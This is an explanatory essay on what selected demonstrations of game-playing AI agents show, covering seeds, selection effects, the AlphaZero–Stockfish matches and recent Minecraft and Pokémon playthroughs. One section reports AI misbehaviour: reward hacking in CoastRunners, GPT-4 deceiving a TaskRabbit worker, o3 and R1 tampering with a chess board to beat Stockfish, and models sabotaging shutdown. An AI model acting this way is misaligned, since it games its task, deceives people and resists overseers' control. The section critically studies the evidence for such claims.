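# What Selected Demonstrations of Game-Playing AI Agents Show, and How to Test Generalisation Across Seeds and Scenarios

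## Demonstrations, runs and the claims drawn from them

A game-playing AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes a game and acts until the game is over. Researchers have tested AI on games since the field began, and they often introduce a new agent by showing it finish a hard game or beat a strong player. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (October 2026), Faldor, Singh and Raileanu reported that four agents running Google's Gemini model started with nothing in a newly generated Minecraft world and, a little over 27 hours later, killed the Ender Dragon, which is how players finish the game. The technology site Engadget covered the result in Dent's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* (2026). What can a reader conclude about the agents from this result?

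A demonstration shows at least that the agent managed the performance once. Most readers will infer much more, because that is how people judge one another. Someone who finishes Minecraft this week can very likely finish it again next week in a different world, and could easily learn a similar game. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that observers who see a machine perform once likewise credit it with the competence a person would need for that performance. He thinks this estimate is usually far too high, though he offers this as a rule of thumb and gives no count. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, apply the point to the board game Go. People might expect the world's best Go player to cope with a board of another size, lose on purpose and play passable chess. Most game-playing programs of the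 time could do none of this without further training.

### Runs, harnesses and seeds

A run is one attempt from start to finish under fixed settings. A demonstration is a run, match or video that someone has chosen to show. A scenario is the situation the agent faces during a run, such as the level, map, set of rules, opponent or team.

A language model only takes in and produces data, so to play a game it needs a harness, which is software that supplies its observations, stores its notes and turns its output into moves. The Minecraft agents played through Mineflayer, an open-source library that lets a program read a player's surroundings and order the player to walk, dig or attack. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. A result therefore applies only to that combination, and the same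 model may do much better or much worse in a different harness.

An agent's results also depend on chance. Computers usually calculate random numbers from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Three kinds of seed matter for agents. The environment seed determines which world or level the game generates. The sampling seed determines which of many possible outputs a language model produces. The training seed determines the random choices made while a network learns, including the starting values of its connections.

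If researchers ran the Gemini team again in the world where it won, the environment seed would be the same, so the villages, caves and underground stronghold would be in the same places. But the model would sample its outputs afresh, so an agent that walked to a village the first time might fall into lava instead. In a new world, the sampling would differ again, and the nearest village might also be a kilometre further away. The training seed would be the same in both cases because both runs use the same trained model. To vary that seed, Google would have to train Gemini again from the beginning.

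Repeating runs in the same world shows how much the result depends on luck in the agent's own choices, while running the agent in new worlds shows how much it depends on the terrain. Retraining shows whether the training method reliably produces good agents or did so only once. Fifty runs in one world give a decent estimate for that world but no information about how much results differ between worlds. Some Minecraft players keep lists of seeds that put everything useful close together. Faldor and colleagues mention a hobby project in which an agent killed the dragon on a fixed seed of this kind, with hostile monsters mostly switched off, whereas their own team played in a random world. An agent can also grow used to one configuration during training. To prevent this, the developers of Dreamer, an agent that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, reset the game every 30 minutes, according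 to Scientific American.

### Five claims

A reader of the Minecraft result might come away with any of these:

1. It happened once.
2. It happens at a stated rate in these conditions, say in at least eight runs out of ten.
3. It happens across new worlds or levels of the same game.
4. It carries over to games the agents have never met.
5. The agents are generally competent.

A complete record of one run is enough to show that something happened once. Faldor and colleagues kept every program the agents wrote, along with the server log that shows the win. Hidden human help or a forbidden cheat command would refute their claim as stated. The claim includes "with no human intervention", so that needs checking just as much as the dragon's death does.

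That one success also permanently refutes "AI agents cannot finish Minecraft", however lucky the run was, just as one failure refutes "this agent never fails". Neither result gives a success rate. Suppose researchers decide in advance to make exactly one run and publish it whatever happens, and the agent wins. An agent with a 95% success rate is 19 times as likely to win that run as an agent with a 5% rate, so the win is some evidence for the higher rate. But an agent with a 90% rate is only 1.5 times as likely to win as one with a 60% rate. By the usual 95% standard, a single win excludes only success rates below 5%, and a single failure excludes only rates above 95%. These calculations no longer hold if somebody picked the winning run out of several.

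A claim about an agent's success rate needs repeated runs under the same conditions, with every run counted. It also needs a time limit, because an agent that may keep trying for a month will finish more often than one that must stop after a day. A single failure can't refute the claim that an agent succeeds nine times in ten, since such an agent would be expected to fail sometimes. Six failures in ten runs would come close to refuting it, because an agent that good would fail six or more times in only about one in 7,000 sets of ten. Faldor and colleagues say that their single run cannot show how reliably the setup succeeds.

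To claim success across new worlds, researchers have to draw many worlds after finishing the agent, and neither they nor the agent can see those worlds before the test. A clear drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar worlds would refute the claim that the skill carries over intact. The Gemini win provides a little evidence on this question because it took place in one world drawn at random from the set the claim covers. The same win in a world chosen in advance for its convenience would have provided almost no evidence about other worlds.

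More Minecraft runs cannot show whether agents can play games they have never seen. Gemini had learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, so, as Faldor and colleagues note, their run does not test this ability, which researchers call general game playing. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) describes it as the capacity to interpret the rules of a new game on the spot and learn to play it competently. The games researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues propose a demanding standard. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises it as learning a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or massive simulation. An agent that played famous games well but did badly at new ones of similar difficulty would refute a claim that it has this general ability. One win at one unfamiliar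 game would not establish the claim, because a single success is as weak a basis for a claim about games in general as it is for one about Minecraft.

General competence is the hardest to test, partly because it is so vague. Faldor and colleagues lean towards a version of it when they write that complex software engineering and business tasks demand the same long-horizon coding and coordination as their Minecraft run. They may be right. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes human games as an open-ended test of general intelligence in machines, which is far broader than testing on one game. But *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why a good result does not establish which generalisation is correct. Reynolds draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's argument that any set of observations fits several rules, which give different answers for the next case. The Minecraft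 win fits "these agents can finish long tasks by writing programs", "these agents can finish games that people have documented exhaustively online" and "these agents can finish Minecraft on Easy through Mineflayer" equally well. A hundred more wins of the same kind would still fit all three. Separating them requires a test for which they imply different results, such as a long programming task with no guides to draw on. Failure on that task would count against the broadest reading.

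Reynolds adds that evidence for each step of an argument does not automatically support the whole argument. One study might show that an agent wins in new worlds, and another that good game-players make good office assistants. But if the second study used different agents in a different harness, the two together do not support a claim about how the first agent would do in an office. In his example from legal research, vendors advertised their AI tools as free of invented content, citing how they had built them, and a later evaluation found such content in more than 17% of queries.

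Each of the five claims requires more evidence than the one before it, but a later claim does not imply the earlier ones. An agent might learn new games quickly and still finish Minecraft in only one run out of five. A 30% success rate in any world applies to more conditions than a 90% success rate in one particular world, but it means a lower chance of success on each attempt, so a claim about an agent needs both a rate and a range of conditions.

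### Performance and competence

Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished performance, what someone does on an occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of one student who passes an exam by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from nerves. They define a machine's competence as its computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. *Just aware enough* (2026) summarises a related account by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", for reasons other than coincidence. A single demonstration does not show whether a model would succeed reliably.

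A poor score can mislead as much as a good one. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 480 puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. OpenAI's o3 model solved 77% when it received the grids as numbers in text and under 6% when it received them as images; people, who saw images, solved 73%. The researchers also asked for the rule in words and judged by hand whether it was the intended one. With text, the models often reached their answers through accidental features, such as the numbers that stood for colours, so the score overstated their grasp of the intended rules. With images, they stated the intended rule much more often than they produced the right grid, so the score understated it. The models date from 2025 and their scores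 are weak evidence about current ones, but the lesson applies to games, where one harness may supply text and another a picture of the screen.

If competence means success under ideal conditions, a developer can explain away any failure by blaming the conditions. To prevent this, Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, proposes naming the obstacle, removing it and testing again. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but they may only lack the right vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made it much safer to conclude that the linguistic ability itself was missing. The same procedure works for agents. Anthropic's engineers advise that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the usual cause is a broken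 task, so the first step is to repair the task and run it again.

### Comparison with people

Games suit this kind of research because they are fast, cheap and controlled. The score or the win is usually clear, researchers can restart from the same position as often as they like, and millions of people play, which gives a ready yardstick. The yardstick is less straightforward than it looks. Canaan and colleagues list seven respects in which a contest between a person and a machine can be uneven:

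| Respect | An example of the difference |
|---|---|
| Input | OpenAI's agent for the team battle game Dota 2 read the health of every visible unit at once; a person has to click on them one by one |
| Output | The same agent named an ability and its target in a single command; a person needs key presses and mouse movements |
| Experience | A machine may have played far more games than any person could |
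| Knowledge | The chess computer Deep Blue consulted stored openings and endgames during play |
| Compute | A program can search many more positions than a person |
| Psychology | Fear and fatigue affect only the person |
| Common sense | A person guesses at once that coins are worth collecting and fire is not |

In 2019, common sense gave people a large advantage over game-playing agents. Language models have changed that, as Gemini's prior knowledge of Minecraft shows, so the relative advantages of people and agents depend on the kind of agent.

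Developers can remove some of the unevenness between agents and human players. DeepMind limited how many actions per minute its StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, could take, and made it view the map through a movable camera as people do. Madan (2020), in *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, doubts that this was enough, because people waste many of their actions and AlphaStar acted with a precision no person could match. He suggests letting people slow the game down and time each button press frame by frame, so that the contest would be about strategy.

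A comparison with human players also depends on which players are chosen. In an influential study of Atari games, the human standard appears to have been a single professional tester, who scored 20,182 points at *Seaquest*. Madan found a record of 276,510 on a community website. An agent could score several times as much as the tester and still be far below the record. The Minecraft team's time is similarly ambiguous, since it is shorter than the 45 hours that players typically report but more than 200 times the speedrunning record.

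Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine that was practically a human being, and that no win at a single game can establish human-level intelligence. They do not think this makes the contests worthless, and they point out that superhuman speed, which is a problem in a fair match, may be what a practical application needs. The problem of fairness does not arise for most of the five claims. For example, researchers can measure how often an agent finishes Minecraft, and in how many worlds, without comparing it with a human player.

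## How selection weakens the evidence of a demonstration

A single run is fair evidence only if researchers decide to make it in advance and publish it whatever happens. A developer who wants a good video is more likely to run the agent repeatedly and post the run that worked. This creates a selection effect, a distortion caused by choosing what to show based on the outcome. It can happen without anyone lying, since the run in the video is real.

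### One success out of several attempts

Suppose an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its runs, and its developer makes n attempts and posts a video if at least one succeeds. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the developer posts a video with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an agent that wins one run in ten, that probability is 10% with one attempt and about 88% with 20. An agent that wins nine runs in ten would almost certainly yield a video from 20 attempts too, and the two videos might look much the same.

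If developers make 20 undisclosed attempts and publish a video of one success, an agent with a 95% success rate is only about 1.6 times as likely to produce such a video as an agent with a 5% success rate. If they announce a single run in advance, the first agent is 19 times as likely to succeed.

A viewer who knows nothing about an agent might treat every success rate p from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior), which gives an average estimate of 0.50. After seeing a result, the viewer weights each possible rate by the chance that it would have produced that result. For one unselected success, that chance is p, so higher rates get more weight and the average rises to 2/3, or about 0.67.

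If the viewer knows only that at least one of 20 hidden attempts succeeded, the weight for a success rate p is 1 − (1 − p)^20. This is 0.88 at a success rate of 10% and 0.99 at 20%, so only very low rates lose much weight. The new average is (n + 3)/(2n + 4) for n attempts, or 0.52 for 20, so the video barely changes the estimate.

A confidence interval leads to the same conclusion without a prior. The exact 95% interval for one success in one run is 2.5% to 100%, where the lower end is the success rate at which a win would have had a 2.5% chance. The limit given earlier for a single win was 5% because it put the whole 5% allowance for error at the lower end, whereas this interval splits it between the two ends. If there were hidden attempts, the lower limit falls to roughly 2.5% divided by the number of attempts.

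| Attempts behind the video | Chance that a 10% agent yields a video | Average estimate after seeing it | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.67 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.57 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.13% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.50 | 0.025% |

A success selected from n attempts still rules out success rates far below one in n. Random button presses would not kill Minecraft's Ender Dragon even in 20 million attempts, so a genuine recording of the kill rules out blind luck, however many failures came before it. But the recording doesn't show whether the agent usually or seldom wins.

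The attempts may be spread across many developers. If 100 hobbyists each try once with an agent that succeeds 3% of the time, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will succeed and can truthfully post that it worked the first time.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If an agent always makes the same moves in the same world, 20 attempts there count as one, and the other 19 do not make a lucky success more likely.

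### Where choices enter

The most obvious form of selection is picking which run to show, but a developer makes many other choices before a demonstration. For example, the developer chooses a checkpoint, which is a copy of a network saved partway through training.

| What somebody chooses | An invented example |
|---|---|
| The run | A developer records ten runs and posts the one that reached the end |
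| The stopping time | A developer ends a match at a moment when the agent is ahead |
| The game | A laboratory trains agents on 50 games and writes about the best result |
| The difficulty | An agent dies on Hard and then wins on Easy, and the video's title names only the game |
| The world seed | A hobbyist tries several worlds and shows the one with the stronghold near the start |
| The checkpoint | A team saves its network every hour and shows the copy that happened to play best |
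| The harness | After each death a developer adds another hint to the agent's instructions, until it wins |
| The edit | A six-hour run becomes a four-minute video, without the part where a person freed a stuck agent |
| Publication | Thirty teams try a game, and only the two that succeed write about it |

These choices multiply, so even modest numbers of each can produce many attempts. Running three checkpoints five times in each of four worlds gives 60 attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has a 1 in 20 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 95%.

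Stopping early can turn an even contest into a win. Suppose two equally good programs play a game without draws, and the developer of one ends the match as soon as his program is three wins ahead. If he plays up to 100 games, he gets that lead about 76% of the time.

Revising the harness is a harder case, because the failures before the last revision belong to a different system. The developer may have fixed the problem, and the final version might win nine times in ten. But the fixes address what went wrong in those runs, often in one world, and the winning run can't show whether they help anywhere else. To find out, the developer has to stop changing the harness and start a new count of wins and losses in new worlds.

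Some choices narrow the claim without biasing the evidence, such as when a team chooses Easy difficulty before the first run and says so. But if the team switches to Easy because the agent kept dying on Hard, and doesn't report the Hard runs, viewers will overestimate the agent.

### Why the best score tends to fall

Selection distorts scores as well as single wins. A measured score reflects both ability and luck, and the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. That luck does not carry over to the next test, so the score tends to drop. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

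If 20 versions of an agent each win half their games in the long run, and each plays 100 games, most will win between 40 and 60, and the best will win about 59 on average. If the developer announces a 59% win rate and someone else repeats the test with the same version, it will win about 50, even though the agent has not changed.

In *Something will get that best score*, Rollason ran this kind of test on random numbers instead of real game-playing programs. He set up 32 imaginary versions with true strengths close to 50 and simulated 200 games for each. In the batch he prints, the top scorer won 122 games and lost 78. A standard statistical test applied to that result alone gives a 99.9% probability that the version is better than its opponents. Its true strength was 49.71, slightly worse than even and 21st among the 32.

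This batch was unusually misleading. A result that has about a one in 1,100 chance of occurring for a single version has roughly a 3% chance of occurring at least once among 32. But a more typical batch would also mislead, since the best of 32 equally strong versions would win about 57% of 200 games on average.

Rollason also simulated a developer who makes 32 variants of a program, keeps the top scorer and repeats the process until there are ten new versions. With 50 games per variant, about 21% of the projects ended with a program weaker than the original. With 400 games almost none did, but the projects still achieved less than half the improvement that perfect selection would have brought.

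When versions differ a lot in skill and each plays many games, the top scorer is probably the best one. Its score is still likely to be somewhat higher than its true average. A developer can use that score to choose a version, but should then run the chosen version on new games and report those results.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In December 2017 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself and had beaten Stockfish, an open-source program that had won the 2016 computer championship. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a match of 100 games at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It won 25 of its 50 games with White but only three of its 50 with Black.

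The paper ended with ten example games, and AlphaZero won every one. Ten games chosen at random from the match would have included about three wins and seven draws, and the chance that all ten would be wins was about one in 1.3 million. Two of the ten were wins with Black, and the whole match had only three of those. The Chessgames.com page *AlphaZero* lists the match standing as 10–0, although the description underneath gives the 28 wins in 100 games.

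This did little harm to the main claim, because the same paper printed a table of all the results, showing how often AlphaZero won. The choice of games mattered more to people who wanted to see where the program was weak. The Register's *Checkmate* reported an analysis by José Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, who pointed out that scientific papers usually include examples of a system doing badly so that others can build on them. DeepMind had published none of the eight games that AlphaZero lost to the program Elmo at shogi, or Japanese chess.

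The objections to the playing conditions were more serious, since unfair conditions would have affected the table as well. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* quotes a long comment by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. He objected that a fixed minute per move made Stockfish's code for deciding when to spend extra time useless. He also said that DeepMind had used a year-old version, running on more parallel threads than anyone had tested much, with far too small a hash table, which stores positions the program has already analysed. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the hardware and said Stockfish had basically been running on his laptop. That was an exaggeration, given the 64 threads, but AlphaZero did have four of Google's specialised chips for neural networks.

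Settings that handicap an opponent inflate the score, whether or not anyone chose them for that purpose. Nothing here shows that DeepMind tried several settings and kept the most favourable.

A year later the same team published a larger evaluation in the journal *Science*. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, changed most of the disputed conditions:

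| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games in the main match | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's resources | 64 threads, 1 GB hash table | 44 processor cores, 32 GB hash table |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score, with a draw as half a point | 64% | 57.45% |
| Chess games released | 10, all wins | 210, including draws and losses |

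Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's lead shrank from about 100 points to about 52 on the Elo scale, the chess rating scale. Luck alone would seldom produce a drop that large. DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero between the matches, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the settings. Still, the results fit the view that the 2017 conditions had exaggerated the margin.

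AlphaZero's advantage over Stockfish did not come from the match conditions. With ample time and hardware of the kind used in the computer championship, Stockfish won six games out of 1,000. Silver and colleagues also played matches from popular human openings, from the championship's own set of openings, against a newer version of Stockfish, and against one with a strong book of prepared openings. AlphaZero won them all. Each of these matches changed a condition that a critic could suspect DeepMind of choosing for convenience. In other matches, AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as long as AlphaZero.

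The hardware question stayed partly open. Each program ran on the kind of chip it was designed for, and Silver and colleagues note that Stockfish cannot use the specialised chips that AlphaZero had. Pete also describes Lc0, an open-source project that set out to replicate AlphaZero. Outsiders could test Lc0 themselves, which they could not do with AlphaZero.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) offered the 210 chess games and 100 shogi games for download in *AlphaZero*, a post on DeepMind's website, along with a top 20 chosen by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler. According to McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, 110 of the 210 came from the main match, so most of that match's 1,000 games remained unseen, but chess players could now replay games that AlphaZero had drawn or lost.

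The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. That conclusion depends more on the choice of games than on whether the margin over Stockfish was 100 points or 52. The games were chess, shogi and Go, all board games in which both players can see everything. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each, so the generality belongs to the learning method rather than to any one trained program.

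### Demonstrations of bad behaviour

The same arithmetic applies when someone shows an agent misbehaving. If an agent does something alarming in one run out of 1,000, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and that transcript may be the only one anybody reads.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the aim is to finish the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise the score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

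One such run is enough to prove that CoastRunners can reward a player more for circling than for finishing, no matter how many other runs OpenAI made. It does not show how often training leads to circling, and OpenAI does not say how many training runs it made. It also does not show how common such loopholes are in games generally. CoastRunners was one of several games the company was training on, and people who write about a failure naturally pick a game that had one. If one game in 50 had a loophole of this kind, a laboratory that trained agents on 100 games would have an 87% chance of finding at least one.

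The game's scoring is a better reason than the video to expect the circling to recur. DeepMind (2020) explains the circling as a mistake in reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal to make learning easier. The points for targets made circling the best strategy. If that is right, a more capable learner would be more likely to find the lagoon. This argument doesn't depend on how the video was chosen.

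With language models such an explanation is often missing, so claims depend more on striking transcripts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, and argues that much of the best-known evidence is anecdotal. Its main example is the story that OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what other hints the model received.

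Summerfield and colleagues compare this with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which became famous as an invented phrase. But researchers noted down the most impressive moments from years of signing without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn language, documented all of Nim's interactions with his trainers. From the full record he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see, and funding for the field collapsed after he published.

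Summerfield and colleagues accept the use of examples but want researchers to report with each one how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances. They discuss a study in which researchers set language models to play chess against Stockfish and reported that some cheated by tampering with the stored position. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept counts as "often", while DeepSeek's R1 did so in 8%. An anecdote about either model would have looked the same. They also object that the study's definition of a hack included moves that were merely unexpected and might just have been bad chess.

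The usual reply is that an existence proof justifies further investigation. One counterexample refutes a claim that a model never does something, however hard the testers looked for it. A rare failure may matter a great deal in a widely used model, since a rate of one in 1,000 means about 1,000 failures in a million runs. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), who also want stronger evidence in this field, agree that observed behaviour alone can justify monitoring, further investigation and disclosure. They add that uncertain evidence sometimes justifies action but should not be described as settled.

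Summerfield and colleagues answer with the example of a tennis player who calls a ball out when it was in. She may have cheated or made a mistake, and we can tell which only from her other calls. They concede that when models change every few months, it is sometimes right to publish early without every check.

The reply justifies the decision to investigate, but it does not support claims about how often a model misbehaves or why, which the investigation has to establish. The answers can change how the behaviour is interpreted. For example, Gupta and colleagues recount that one team reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and a second team then traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

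Researchers who count every run can still be selective in how they score them. Gupta and colleagues took a fixed set of model outputs and had language models judge them under different settings. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on how it treated borderline scores. Someone could therefore have chosen settings that gave a more alarming or more reassuring figure, without any new runs. Games usually leave less room for this because the rules determine who won, but deciding whether an agent cheated or played creatively still requires a judge.

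### What developers can disclose

The easiest remedy is to report the number of attempts and the number of wins. Suppose two developers each run their agent 20 times and post one winning run, but one agent won once and the other won 18 times. A viewer who starts with a uniform prior and knows only that each video came from 20 attempts should estimate both success rates at 52%. If the developers also publish their win counts, the estimates become 9% and 86%. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 0.1% to 25% for the first agent and 68% to 99% for the second. A developer with a reliable agent therefore gives viewers much weaker evidence of its reliability by posting only the video.

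The count has to cover every launch, including crashes, runs abandoned early and runs with older versions of the harness. Developers may have good reasons to set some of these aside. For example, a server failure is weak evidence about the agent. But if developers drop runs without mentioning them, readers can't judge the reasons, and developers can easily blame the server for a run that was already going badly. Listing the launches by version helps readers see how many came after the last change.

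Readers also need to know the stopping rule. A final score of 12–9 is weaker evidence if the developer meant to stop at the first three-win lead than if he had planned 21 games from the start. Similarly, a developer who made one run and would have published it either way can end up with the same video as one who kept trying until it worked. With recent playthroughs by language-model agents, it is worth checking which happened. Trying until something works is a reasonable way to use an agent when failures have little consequence and a success is easy to recognise. The matching measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is hard to interpret unless the developer states k.

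Complete logs let other people check the count and look for help that the video left out, such as a person freeing a stuck agent. They should include failures, which often reveal more about an agent's weaknesses than wins do. Faldor and colleagues kept the right kind of record for their winning Minecraft run, but readers would need one for every launch to calculate a success rate.

Logs can't prove that every run was reported, because a developer can easily delete the failed ones. Preregistration, a public commitment made beforehand, is harder to get around. If a developer announces ten runs in ten new worlds and then posts seven logs, everyone can see that three are missing.

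## Single recorded playthroughs by language-model agents

Since May 2025, AI agents have finished several long commercial games, often on a live stream. Most of the agents' developers kept fuller records than an edited video, so readers can learn how an agent won and how much help it had.

| Game | Agent | Reported | What the agent received from the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Blue | Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | Text from the game's memory, with a screenshot |
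| Pokémon Red | Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | Screenshots, with some information from the game's memory |
| Pokémon FireRed | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Screenshots only |
| Portal | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Screenshots and the character's position |
| Pokémon Red | Jev | September 2026 | A list of choices |
| Minecraft | Four Gemini 4 Argon agents | October 2026 | Text about the player and the blocks and creatures nearby |

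Anthropic makes Claude. All of these agents except Jev are language models.

### Minecraft

Google's Minecraft run is the easiest to examine because Faldor and colleagues kept a record of it. Each of the four players was a general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon coding agent. The agent wrote a short program, such as one to walk to a certain spot and mine all the iron ore nearby, then read the output and wrote the next program. The output gave the agent's position, health and inventory, or the error it had hit. Together, the four agents wrote 2,783 programs before the win, and 22% ended in an error.

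Some of the play was ingenious. The dragon lives in a separate region called the End, which players reach through a portal in an underground stronghold. An item called an Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold when thrown. One agent threw two of them from different places, recorded their positions every 50 milliseconds and calculated where their lines of flight crossed. That point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and only 43 metres from the portal room.

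The fight went much less well. It took nearly 14 of the 27 hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. Crystals on top of tall pillars heal the dragon. Any guide to the fight explains this, but no agent pointed it out until almost eight hours after the portal opened. Once the team had destroyed all ten crystals, the dragon died within 40 minutes.

The players died 605 times in total, about once every three minutes. Some deaths were deliberate, because jumping into the void is a quick way for players to respawn at their beds. A player who dies in Minecraft drops everything it is carrying but can keep playing. In Hardcore mode, where death is permanent, the same play would have failed long before any player saw the dragon.

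The harness gave the agents information that human players don't get. Mineflayer listed the exact blocks around them, including those behind solid rock, and revealed the dragon's internal state. A plugin also planned their walking routes. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse is still much harder. They also list the Easy setting as a limitation, since monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill.

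The agents also had a web search tool. None of their programs made a network request, and neither the programs nor the chat mentioned a website. This is good but indirect evidence that they did not look up a guide, because they could have searched outside those programs. They hardly needed a guide anyway, because Gemini had learned so much about Minecraft in training.

Faldor and colleagues describe the run as "the first launch we tried", so no failed launches preceded it, but they warn that it "cannot show how reliably the setup succeeds". The winning run cost about $520 at Google's introductory list prices, so expense is not an obvious reason to stop at one run.

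Two community projects had already reported killing the dragon. In one, by a developer who goes by AI Bengineering, a single Claude Opus 5 agent played on Normal difficulty using 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The other, R. Malde's hobby project on a fixed seed, paired a planner with a second model that selected actions. Its agent played on Peaceful, the easiest difficulty.

The three playthroughs are hard to rank. Claude faced stronger monsters than the Gemini team did, but it used tools that people had written to turn its plans into moves. The Gemini team wrote all its own programs but had four agents. Malde's agent had a convenient world and few monsters to fight. Faldor and colleagues believe theirs was the first autonomous completion without a world scouted in advance or any game-specific tools beyond the standard Mineflayer library. The claim to be first would be false without those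 conditions.

### Pokémon with a changing harness

Pokémon Red and Blue are nearly identical role-playing games from the 1990s. The player explores towns, forests and caves, trains captured creatures for battle, wins badges from eight gym leaders and beats the champion of the Pokémon League. The map never changes, so runs differ only in the player's choices and in chance events, such as which wild creatures appear. Battles pause until the player picks a move, which suits a slow language model.

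In March 2025 Joel Zhang, a developer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. Gemini finished the game after 813 hours. Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), calls this a development run because Zhang was still building the harness as the model played and changed it when difficulties arose. For example, Gemini solved two of the four boulder puzzles in Victory Road, the last cave before the Pokémon League, but made slow progress on the other two. Zhang then added another copy of Gemini, given a description of how the boulders move, to help with them.

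Three weeks after that win, Zhang started a new game with the final version of the harness, and Gemini finished in 406.5 hours. This shows that Gemini could complete the whole game at least once without further changes to the harness.

The second run took exactly half as long as the first. It had the complete harness from the beginning, but it also used a later version of the model and a different instruction about prior knowledge. Luck may have helped too. In the Safari Zone, where players have 500 steps to reach the items they need before they must pay to start again, Gemini needed 17 attempts in the first run and five in the second. Two runs are too few to tell which of these factors made the second one faster.

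The harness also compensated for Gemini's difficulty reading the Game Boy screen. It turned information from the game's memory into text, labelled each map tile by type and kept a map of explored areas. Zhang removed the images for part of the game, and Gemini played about as well without them. One extra copy of the model planned routes, and another reviewed the play every 25 turns. A headline saying that Gemini had beaten Pokémon would be true, but readers would probably assume that it played by looking at the screen.

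Besides the two completed runs, the *Gemini 2.5* report charts runs by different Gemini models with another starting creature, and at least one of these stopped before the end.

Anthropic's David Hershey had started a similar stream with Claude earlier in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym. Claude Opus 4.5 got further but spent about 50,000 steps in an office building, where it repeatedly ignored a key card on the floor, and then 112,000 steps in a mansion. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road after about 30,000 steps but was stuck there for months because it did not recognise the floor switches it had to place the boulders on. Opus 4.7 was the first of these models to finish the game, in May 2026.

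The harness changed over time. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (Hu, 2026) describes the early version, which gave Claude text from the game's memory, a navigation tool and a second Claude that criticised the first. By the time of Opus 4.7, Hershey had removed the critic and some visual hints, and had added one tool for enlarging part of the screen and another for storing screenshots. He also let the model press more buttons in one step, so its step count can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

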